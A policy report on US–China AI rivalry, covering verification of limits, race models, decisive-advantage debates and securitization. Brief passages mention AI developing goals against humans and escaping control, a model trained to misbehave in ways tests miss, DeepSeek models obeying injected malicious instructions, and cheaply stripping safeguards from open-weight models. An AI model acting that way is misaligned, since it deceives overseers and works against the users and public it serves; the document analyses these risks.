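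The trade-off disappears if inspectors can do their work without learning anything else useful. Coe and Vaynman show that the two states can then always make a deal, however tempting it would be to cheat. So the importance of AI would not by itself rule out an agreement, but the risk of exposing secrets might, if inspectors could hardly avoid seeing them.

One of their historical examples is Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The inspectors needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work. But a visit would also reveal how his guards protected him, at a time when the United States was helping his domestic opponents to overthrow him and the CIA had already penetrated inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. If China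 refused to let inspectors into a data centre, Washington would have similar trouble working out why.

In the 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of Soviet sites that handled intermediate-range missiles. It then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms, because they might learn about its stealth and radar technology. The 1987 treaty succeeded with a narrower scheme. American negotiators devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

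An AI data centre is hard to inspect without exposing secrets, because the computers that inspectors would want to check may hold a company's models and training methods, its customers' data and perhaps military work. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to do less damage in a country with a free press and civilian-owned sites, since outsiders already know a lot about it. That would make inspections easier for the United States than for China, but American companies also have more technical secrets worth stealing.

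Coe and Vaynman assume that everyone learns immediately when a state succeeds in arming, which is too optimistic for AI. A country could train a powerful AI system in secret and use it for months without being detected, so monitoring would have to be better than their model implies.

### Why dual-use technology is hard to limit

Both problems get worse when a technology has civilian as well as military uses, as nearly all technologies do. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) consider how easily an outsider can tell the military version of a technology from the civilian one, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors have to look harder for cheating when the two versions look alike, and they see more secrets in the process when the technology is widely used.

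Vaynman and Volpe applied these questions to 24 weapons technologies. Some technologies appear more than once because they changed over time.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military version easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970; satellites before 1970. Fewest obstacles to a deal. | Warships, aircraft. States made deals but kept inspections light or did without them. |
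| **Military version hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology. States made deals with intrusive inspections. | Cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, satellites since 1970. Almost no deals. |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone". The only agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. Satellites entered the dead zone during the 1970s, as their uses multiplied and crewed spaceflight turned to space stations, which required spacecraft that could approach and dock. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. When the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans regarded the shuttle as civilian but struggled to find a way to prove it.

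Nuclear power shows that ambiguity between civilian and military use need not, alone, prevent a deal. The same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or for a bomb. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors for industrial espionage, but West Germany accepted inspections. Inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's forces, and German officials saw that openness would reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

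AI looks like a dead-zone technology because the same chips can train a customer-service assistant or a model for planning cyberattacks, and both armies and companies are putting AI to more and more uses. But Vaynman and Volpe studied weapons and the vehicles that carry them, and left out technologies such as electricity that improve weapons but are not weapons themselves. Much of AI belongs in that excluded group. Vaynman and Volpe say that most of the excluded technologies would count as dead-zone cases and that no agreements limit them, but they add that states had little to gain from limiting them. The absence of an electricity treaty is therefore poor evidence about whether states could agree to limit AI, because nobody feared losing control of electricity.

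Some parts of AI are easier for outsiders to observe than others. Cottier and Bye could roughly estimate the computing capacity of Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia from satellite images, but they could not tell what the chips were doing. A limit on the amount of computing is somewhat like a limit on battleships, which spies could count during construction, while a limit on what the computers do is much more like a limit on cyber weapons. Verification will therefore look harder to a government that considers AI as a whole than to one that considers only giant data centres.

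Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that the technology alone does not settle the matter. Vaynman argues in a later book, summarised by New Books Network, that uncertainty caused by domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control between adversaries possible.

### What the leader and the follower will accept

A limit can apply equally to both countries and still favour one of them. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead, as McGuire estimates. If both countries froze their AI at its present level, the United States would keep that lead for as long as the freeze lasted, and China would give up its chance of catching up. If they agreed instead on a ceiling somewhat above today's best models, American labs would reach it first and have to wait. At the present pace, Chinese labs would reach it about eight months later, so the United States would be giving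 up its lead by agreeing to the ceiling.

Naval negotiators argued over the same problem in London in 1930. The United States wanted Japan to accept 60 per cent of the American strength in heavy cruisers, and Japan wanted 70. Jervis quotes a Japanese spokesman as saying that the ten-point difference would make it possible for America to attack. American naval officers privately accepted that the lower ratio endangered Japan's supremacy in its home waters. If, as Wang estimates, the United States has about seven times as much compute as China, a freeze on compute today would hold China to about 14 per cent of the American level.

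China might still want a freeze if it expected to do worse without one. Its government could see a freeze as protection if it agreed with Wang that the gap in compute is widening. But if Chinese leaders think they can catch up, as McGuire reports, they would see a freeze as a way to keep China behind.

The leader and the follower also have different things to hide. In the 1950s Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which each superpower would let the other photograph its territory from the air. According to War on the Rocks, the plan promised the Americans a great deal of intelligence at a time when the Soviet Union's security depended on concealing its weakness. In the early 1930s, according to Coe and Vaynman, the British navy's political chief similarly feared that inspectors would discover the "bareness of the cupboard" and that France would then stop believing Britain's promise to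 defend it. France wanted inspections because it needed to be sure that Germany remained weaker.

American AI companies would worry mainly that Chinese inspectors might take their methods back to China. China would have more to fear from American inspectors learning about its shortages. Some Chinese labs use smuggled chips, and an inspector who found them could help the US government cut off the supply. China may therefore see an offer of mutual openness as a threat, even if the United States considers it generous.

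A country with a large lead risks less if a rival cheats. In the hydrogen bomb debate Jervis describes, opponents of a crash programme thought the American margin was big enough to keep the country safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead on the bomb. Supporters thought a Soviet lead would be nearly catastrophic. Parrack's case for pacing relies on reasoning like the opponents', with spare compute as the margin of safety.

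McGuire, by contrast, would widen the American lead before negotiating seriously. A bigger lead would give the United States more room to take risks and give China good reason to want the leader to stop. But Jervis warned that when one state becomes secure by growing much stronger than the rest, the others become more fearful and arm themselves further. If China fell further behind, it might spend even more on catching up, and it would have more weaknesses to hide from inspectors. The United States would also give up a larger lead if it agreed to a limit that let China catch up.

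## How does belief in a decisive advantage from AGI raise the cost of restraint?

A country that slows its AI development for a year normally risks some income and some military strength, and it can hope to recover both. But if its government believes that the first country to build AGI will dominate all the others, it will fear that the country could lose its independence because of the delay. It might then refuse a limit on AI even if the limit would make a catastrophe much less likely.

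### What would make one country dominant?

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve "complete world domination". The EA Forum's online encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that this may be much harder to achieve than the ability to destroy a rival. Russia could destroy the United States with nuclear weapons but can't dominate it, because the United States could retaliate. Even a monopoly on a new weapon may not be enough. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 but did not stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb.

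Bostrom thought the leader's prospects depended on how long AI would take to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that takes days, the leader will probably finish before anyone else starts, so an American lead of six to nine months could be decisive. If it takes decades, several countries will go through it at the same time, and a lead of that size would hardly matter.

People who expect a fast transition usually argue that AI will take over AI research. In September 2026, 22 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, published a paper about this possibility. According to 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*, a Korean news report, AI did 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development tasks under human supervision in August, up from 1 per cent in March. The researchers think that within two years AI could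 do most research projects that now take months. They call the resulting speed-up an "intelligence explosion", in which years of progress take only months. If AI made research ten times as fast, a country that reached this stage eight months before its rival would make as much progress in those eight months as it now makes in nearly seven years.

But research also needs computing power for experiments, and hiring a million AI researchers does not create more chips. A rival might also steal the leader's models. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that the original Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, quoted in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), says Chinese scientists tend to expect a slower path, in which AI reaches human-level intelligence partly by learning from the physical world through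 robots.

A sudden advantage might also come in cyberwarfare. In his Senate testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) imagined an AI company that could supply the equivalent of a million top programmers at the touch of a button. Mitre is a vice president of RAND, a think tank that does much of its work for the US government. He warned that AGI might produce a "wonder weapon" extremely good at finding and exploiting flaws in an enemy's computer systems. He presented this as a possibility to plan for. The advantage might not last, because defenders could use similar AI to find and fix the same flaws, and a country only months behind would have tools nearly as good.

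Katzke and Futerman hold that superintelligence would be decisive only if it could undermine nuclear deterrents, because a country that could still retaliate with nuclear weapons would be hard to dominate. It might do so by tracking submarines and mobile launchers, disrupting the links that carry launch orders or guiding better missile defences. The attacker would need near-perfect results without a full rehearsal. If it stopped 99 per cent of the roughly 600 warheads that analysts estimated China had in 2025, about six would still get through.

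Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that he doubted AGI would give a country a decisive advantage. He said Bessent has claimed that a Chinese superintelligence could demolish America's cyber and nuclear capabilities, but that people who work on nuclear security find this very hard to accept. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes a debate over whether AGI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly spread destructive capabilities to more people. If it mainly spread them, the world would be more dangerous, but no single country would dominate it.

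The last mechanism is economic growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, considers whether AI could speed up technology and then industry, as robots build more robots and factories. If a country with a quarter of world output grew by 30 per cent a year while everyone else grew by 3 per cent, it would take about 14 years to reach nine tenths of world output. That would give other countries plenty of time to copy its methods or try to stop it. The country with the best AI models also might not grow fastest, since China has the stronger supply chain for robots.

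Among the claims behind the theory that AGI would give a decisive advantage, the evidence is strongest that it would speed up AI research and weakest that it could defeat nuclear deterrents. This is a problem for the theory because dominating China or the United States would probably require both.

Governments could act on the belief even if it is false. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the arrival of AGI. Those who thought whoever got AGI first would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. The participants came with their own views, so the belief may not have made them favor aggression. Hawkish people may find the belief more convincing.

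### How a race reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a weaker team can beat a stronger one by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

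In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, a team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team builds a working AI, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Belief in a decisive strategic advantage raises e, because being dominated by a rival is much worse than buying its software.

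In the simplest case, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, because who owns the AI matters only if it works. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added x to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

s = µ / (e × n)

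or at complete safety if that comes to more than 1. With µ = 1, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster.

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, e = 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **2 teams, e = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **5 teams, e = 0.5** | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| **5 teams, e = 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |

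More enmity between teams raises the risk in every case. Adding teams usually raises it too, but can lower it if capability matters far more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

Armstrong and colleagues were more surprised to find that the danger increases as teams learn about their own and each other's capabilities, and is lowest when they know neither. A team that learns it is weak has reason to take more risks, and a leader that learns its rival is close has reason to take fewer safety precautions.

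In the model, when everyone's capability is public, the leader's level of safety equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, where e measures how much it fears a rival's victory. A lead of 0.25 therefore gives a safety level of 50 per cent when e is 0.5, and 25 per cent when e is 1. This partly supports the case for a larger American lead, since a leader that is further ahead can take more precautions. But the same lead produces less safety as the leader's fear of a rival's victory grows.

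The model greatly simplifies the US–China race. Several companies compete inside each country, so the real race has more than two teams. The model's teams also can't make agreements, so they can use information about each other only to race, whereas two governments with a deal could use it to check compliance. The result about information is therefore a poor argument against inspections, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

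### When does restraint pay?

A government that considers slowing down has to compare two dangers. If C is the cost of a catastrophe and D is the cost of a rival's dominance, restraint pays when

(fall in the chance of catastrophe) × C > (rise in the rival's chance of dominance) × D

Suppose a slowdown would cut the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points and raise the rival's chance of dominance by 10 points. The government is indifferent if it considers rival dominance half as bad as catastrophe (0.05 × C = 0.10 × D, where C is the harm from catastrophe and D is the harm from rival dominance). If it considers dominance worse than that, it will race. Enmity (e) in the race model expresses the same comparison, so the break-even point is e = 0.5.

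Belief in a decisive advantage raises both numbers on the right-hand side, because a government that holds it expects losing to be worse and thinks a rival who pulls ahead is more likely to become dominant. Suppose the 10-point figure assumes that AGI is certain to make the winner dominant. A government that thought the chance was only one in ten would reduce the figure to 1 point. Restraint would then be the better choice unless rival dominance were more than five times as bad as catastrophe.

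Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence and then either lose control of it or dominate. They assume that the US government regards loss of control and Chinese dominance as equally bad. The government therefore goes ahead, although doing so puts all of humanity at risk.

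In both examples the rival keeps going. If the rival also agrees to stop, and the United States can verify this, the second term shrinks. If China could get the extra 10 points only by cheating undetected, and the chance of that is 20 per cent, its chance of dominance rises by only 2 points. A 5-point fall in the chance of catastrophe then justifies the deal unless Chinese dominance is more than 2.5 times as bad as catastrophe. A government that considered the two equally bad would accept any deal in which the chance of undetected cheating was below 50 per cent. The chance of catastrophe would probably fall by more than 5 points, because Chinese systems could also cause one.

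This calculation favors the deal by assuming that the United States keeps its lead if China complies and can resume work in time if China cheats. If a limit lets China catch up, the second term stays above zero even when nobody breaks the rules. Nobody can measure these probabilities well, so two officials who accept the same rule could reach opposite conclusions because one expects a 5-point fall in risk and the other expects a 2-point fall.

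### Racing, mutual restraint and sabotage

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AGI within the decade, followed by an intelligence explosion. He wrote that countries that have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman). He wanted the United States and its allies to build it first through a government-led project, with much tighter security at AI labs. He doubted that a treaty could hold, because either side might quickly break out of it and win. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a similar "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AGI.

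Aschenbrenner also takes loss of control seriously. He argued that a large lead would let the United States use some of that time for safety work, while a lead of a couple of months would force it to rush. The race model gives the same result when capabilities are public.

Katzke and Futerman reply that the beliefs behind the race are good reasons not to race. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would be militarily decisive and that governments know this. China would then see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack the data centres before the project was complete. China could steal the work and keep pace if American security were poor, and would have more reason to attack if it were good.

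The United States could avoid this if China did not understand what superintelligence meant, but then there would be no rival to race. It could try to hide the project, but data centres of that size are hard to hide. China might also hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close for the United States to spare any time for safety.

The same belief implies that loss of control is more likely and more harmful, because a system can gain a decisive advantage only if it improves too fast for others to keep up. Researchers would have very little time to adapt their methods of control, and the system would be strong enough to defeat any army. Even if researchers kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have as great an advantage over other Americans as over China. Katzke and Futerman doubt that democracy would survive such an imbalance of power.

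They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country and a mutual race is worth 1. If only one country races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If p is the chance that the other country holds back, the expected value of restraint is 10p and that of racing is 2p + (1 − p). Restraint is therefore the better choice whenever p is above one in nine, so even weak verification could be enough to justify it.

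The conclusion depends heavily on valuing racing alone at 2. If it were worth 9, a country would need to be more than 50 per cent sure that its rival would hold back. If it were worth more than 10, the country would race however much it trusted its rival. Someone who shares Aschenbrenner's confidence that the United States could win, keep control and avoid a war would choose a number that high. Katzke and Futerman are right that a government certain of gaining a decisive advantage should expect its rival to react violently. But a government that only suspects it would gain one might keep racing, and its rival might not be alarmed enough to attack.

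Their optimism about verification is also harder to justify now. They concede that general limits on AI are unlikely to succeed, but they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, which would keep it out of Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone. In 2026, however, companies that sell AI to the public are using it to automate their own research. From outside, a superintelligence project might look like an ordinary AI company with very large data centres. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, still use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

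In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also expect rivals to attack a bid for dominance, but they think the threat of attack could keep the peace. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to build a superintelligence to dominate the rest, others could disrupt the project with cyberattacks or, if those failed, bomb its data centres. Each country would hold back because it knew this, even if it didn't trust the others.

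David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants a halt to superintelligence, replied that the scheme would need changes to meet the conditions for deterrence. Deterrence requires each side to know which act will bring punishment and to see when the other commits it. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but the start of runaway AI research may look like ordinary activity at a data centre. A rival might notice it too late, or strike too early because it fears missing it.

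RAND's Michael Mazarr and colleagues also questioned the strategy in a commentary. The comparison with the Cold War does seem weak, because a country that can retaliate after a nuclear attack doesn't need to strike first. Sabotage works only if it comes before the other side finishes building AGI, so each country has a reason to act early. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war, and attacks on data centres would be unlikely to reduce that risk.

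*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making it less dangerous for the United States to lose the AGI race, rather than trying to win it or slow AI progress. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. If this worked, a Chinese lead would do less harm and be less likely to result in dominance, so restraint would be less risky for the United States even without China's agreement.

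### Do Chinese leaders believe in a decisive advantage?

Thompson often hears that the United States can't slow down unless China does, and that China won't. How much China would gain from an American slowdown depends partly on whether its leaders are trying to reach superintelligence first. Public evidence suggests that they have mostly had other priorities so far.

Sheehan says Xi sees AI as a way to improve a huge number of industries. Xi's main AI policy, "AI+", applies it to fields such as manufacturing and scientific research. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) similarly describes officials who want AI in every part of the economy, in forms they can monitor and steer. *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, a June 2026 essay in the Communist Party theory journal 红旗文稿, called AI a new kind of production tool and denied that it was a separate "mind". It said that global competition was moving from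 model size to practical use, where China was strong. That position is closer to Ding's theory of diffusion than to Aschenbrenner's view.

Chinese leaders fear falling behind. At a Shanghai conference in July 2026, Xi warned against "new historical injustices" in the AI era. Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating 'new historical injustices' in AI era*, described his presence as a sign that Beijing was making AI a pillar of its geopolitical strategy. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Xi Jinping warns of 'new historical injustice' in AI* (2026) said the phrase draws on a familiar Chinese account of what the country suffered by missing earlier technological revolutions. This fear could make Beijing reject an uneven deal even if Chinese leaders don't believe AGI would give one country a decisive advantage.

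Chinese AI companies sound more ambitious than the government. A leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting shows that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was committed to building AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, who calls himself an outlier, thinks Chinese firms take AGI and self-improving AI more seriously than most people realise. In *Trump on superintelligence*, a blog post on the Chinese debate, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that the developer Zhipu wants its next model to train itself entirely. The writer's impression is that Chinese AI companies increasingly believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

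American ideas about superintelligence are also reaching Chinese readers. People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, ran *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (彭 and 曾, 2026), a dialogue on why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. In August, *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究* (余, 2026), a column on the Sina Finance website, summarised Aschenbrenner's forecasts, including the intelligence explosion.

On 16 November 2026 the Party's leading theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an intelligence explosion and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers may take the warning as the journal's own view, and it did not call for slower development. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reported that two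 months earlier China's state security minister had listed six main risks of AI, including a threat to the regime, while Beijing rejected American calls to slow down.

*Qiushi* warned of a danger to everyone but did not mention a decisive advantage for the winner. A government that believed only in the danger would find restraint fairly easy to accept, because it would expect restraint to greatly reduce the chance of catastrophe and only slightly raise its rival's chance of dominance. But Party journals are a weak guide to Xi's private views, and American statements could change his mind. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which he hoped might lead to an "eternal 1991". If Chinese leaders conclude that the United States is seeking permanent dominance and could achieve it, they will have reason to race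 or to sabotage American projects, even if they never wanted dominance themselves.

For now, 10 percentage points looks like too high an estimate of how much a short American slowdown would raise China's chance of dominance, but the rise would not be zero. Chorzempa says Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers, so they could close the gap during a pause whether or not Xi believed the winner would take everything.

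## What happens once AI is framed as a matter of national security?

In October 2016, the Obama White House published a report on the future of AI. It dealt mostly with jobs, fairness and safety, and barely mentioned China. In 2026, two House committee chairmen said that Airbnb and the maker of the coding tool Cursor threatened critical infrastructure by building products on "Chinese Communist AI models" (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*, 2026).

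AI and China's ability to build it both improved enormously between 2016 and 2026, which explains much of the change. But somebody also had to persuade officials to think of AI as a danger from an enemy. Political scientists call this securitization, the process of coming to treat an issue as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures. Securitization matters for the sceptics' fourth premise, that governments put their position relative to a rival above safety that both would share. If persuasion helped to make that premise true, officials might also be persuaded to give shared safety more weight.

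### How an issue becomes a security threat

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out securitization theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Securitization (Copenhagen School)* (2025), they kept the traditional idea that security is about survival, but applied it to the economy, society, politics and the environment as well as the military. In their account, someone with authority declares that a danger threatens the existence of a "referent object", meaning something people value, such as a state. If an audience accepts this claim, leaders can take steps that ordinary politics would not allow, such as acting in secret or suspending normal rules.

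Declaring AI a matter of national security is a "speech act", meaning that saying the words is itself an action. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* compares it to making a promise or naming a ship. But the declaration needs an audience to accept it, and that audience differs from case to case. A commerce secretary can impose some export controls with a letter, while a law against Chinese AI models needs a majority in Congress.

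*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the EA Forum, gives an example. If one country builds a coal plant near a border and the smoke kills ten people a year in the country next door, nobody expects the neighbour to bomb the plant. If the first country fires a missile that kills five, bombing the launch site becomes a serious option. Only the missile counts as a security matter, even though the smoke kills more people. The theory is about how dangers get this status, whether they are real, exaggerated or imaginary.

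In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) examined 25 American texts and found two ways of presenting AI as a security issue. Some writers described a threat from an adversary and called for urgent action, while others described risks without any particular enemy and called for precautions and regulation. Militarization made up 10.67 per cent of the topics they coded in a report by the National Security Commission on AI, which they date to 2019, but only 1.60 per cent in Biden's 2023 executive order. Regulation made up 3.34 per cent of topics in the report and 20.32 per cent in the order. The commission also mentioned China 696 times. However, a national security commission would be expected to write about the military, and counting topics can't show whether anyone was convinced.

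### Threats to humanity as a whole

Buzan and Wæver later used the word macrosecuritization for cases in which the thing to be protected is larger than a state, such as a civilisation or all of humanity. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Groups of Chinese and Western scientists have issued similar warnings. The people behind these warnings wanted governments to protect everyone from AI, and an American or Chinese victory in the competition over AI would not achieve that.

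The political scientist Nathan Sears studied ten attempts to get great powers to act on threats to humanity, including campaigns on atomic energy, biological weapons, the ozone hole, global warming and AI, to find out why they so often fail to act. According to *Against Aschenbrenner*, he found that in each failure the case for protecting the nation won, so great powers did not agree that humanity's survival came first. After 1945 many scientists and politicians wanted international control of atomic energy. But Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it, according to *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a blog post on a 2026 article that builds on Sears's work.

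Sears's explanation is close to being true by definition, because great powers that had agreed to put humanity first would already have been most of the way to success. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) also find that campaigns on nuclear weapons and climate change have failed. But they look for the reason in how people think about time, since talk of an existential threat implies that humanity's time could run out.

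The partial successes may be more informative. Sears counted four: the ozone hole, nuclear winter, nuclear non-proliferation and biological weapons. Phasing out the chemicals that damage ozone did little to the military balance. The non-proliferation treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union keep their nuclear weapons while stopping most other countries from getting any. In those two cases at least, the great powers could protect humanity without losing ground to each other, as we would expect if weak separability holds.

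A threat to humanity can also justify drastic measures. *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) asks whether an earlier proposal by Sears would safeguard humanity or globalise power. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells mention mass surveillance to stop people from developing destructive technologies as an extreme example of where securitization could lead.

### The framing of AI in Washington

Congress set up the National Security Commission on AI in 2018, with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as its chair. In its final report in March 2021, the commission said the United States was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". It recommended staying at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking.

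The Biden administration soon went further. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It also barred Americans without a licence from helping Chinese factories make such chips. Officials argued that China could use the chips to design weapons and to watch its own people. The controls held back civilian AI in China too, since it runs on the same chips.

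By 2025 the idea of a race with China needed little defence. That June Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a guise for censorship and regulation. The centre kept testing models for cyber and biological dangers but also took on assessing foreign AI. Under the Action Plan released in July, it was to check whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points.

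Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) describes an evaluation that covered price as well as security. DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to obey malicious instructions that tried to divert it from the user's task. DeepSeek's models also gave more inaccurate answers on politically sensitive questions, and one American model cost 35 per cent less for the same results. A company should worry about a model that obeys malicious instructions, whichever country it comes from. The price comparison has nothing to do with security, but it is useful to a government that wants people to buy American.

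A year after he renamed the institute, Lutnick used national security powers to restrict an American company. On 12 June 2026 he told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the requirement covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, and calls the step unprecedented. Anthropic disabled both of its newest models. The US government was worried that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might misuse advanced AI, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

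The episode fits the theory's idea of an exceptional measure well. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not legally required to. Lutnick lifted the controls at the end of the month, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and cooperate with the government.

In this case the security frame led the US government to hold back two of the most capable American models, which also complicates the common claim that such a frame makes countries race. Washington showed this restraint without asking China for anything in return. But officials acted because foreigners might use the models, and keeping a model away from foreigners does little to stop its developers from losing control of it.

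### The House report on Chinese models

In November 2026 the two committees that had questioned Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China, published their findings in a joint report. In it, their chairmen compared Chinese open-weight models with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee had warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later paid for a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen think AI models will be harder to remove, because anyone can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product.

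*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes 12 recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, and building an American open-weight alternative.

Some of the dangers they describe depend on the models being Chinese. Beijing could restrict access to future versions once American companies rely on them, or a developer could train a model to behave badly in ways that ordinary tests miss. Other dangers come from open weights. The chairmen warn that Zhipu's newest model can build complete cyberattacks without human help, and that anyone can strip out its safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing. The same would be true of an equally capable American model with open weights, so replacing Chinese models with such American ones would make American companies less dependent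 on Beijing but would still leave hackers able to download equally dangerous models.

Dangerous capabilities in open-weight models would be a good topic for the two governments if they wanted to discuss a shared danger. The House report makes that harder by treating them as part of a Chinese campaign. However, the report has not persuaded its whole audience. Many American companies still use the models, and barring the models from whole sectors would probably need new laws. In September Congress advanced a milder bill, which would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

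### Security in China

Xi introduced the "holistic" concept of national security in April 2014. He listed eleven kinds of security, including military, economic, cultural and ecological. He made political security the foundation, which in practice means above all the Communist Party's hold on power. Official lists have since grown to about twenty fields, including AI.

The Copenhagen theory is awkward to apply to China. It assumes that calling something a security matter lifts it out of ordinary politics, but little falls outside Xi's concept of security. Wæver developed his ideas while thinking about Cold War Europe, and the audience he had in mind could hear at least some of the argument. In China, the people whose agreement matters are mostly senior Party members, who settle such questions in private. Chinese leaders also talk about threats to humanity, and *Chinese Macrosecuritization*,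 a book on Chinese security discourse, traces how Beijing has positioned itself in global debates such as those over nuclear weapons and climate.

The effects on AI are easier to see. China's internet regulator must approve every generative AI service offered in the country and has approved no American frontier model, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. In the United States, the Department of War and some other agencies bar Chinese models from their systems.

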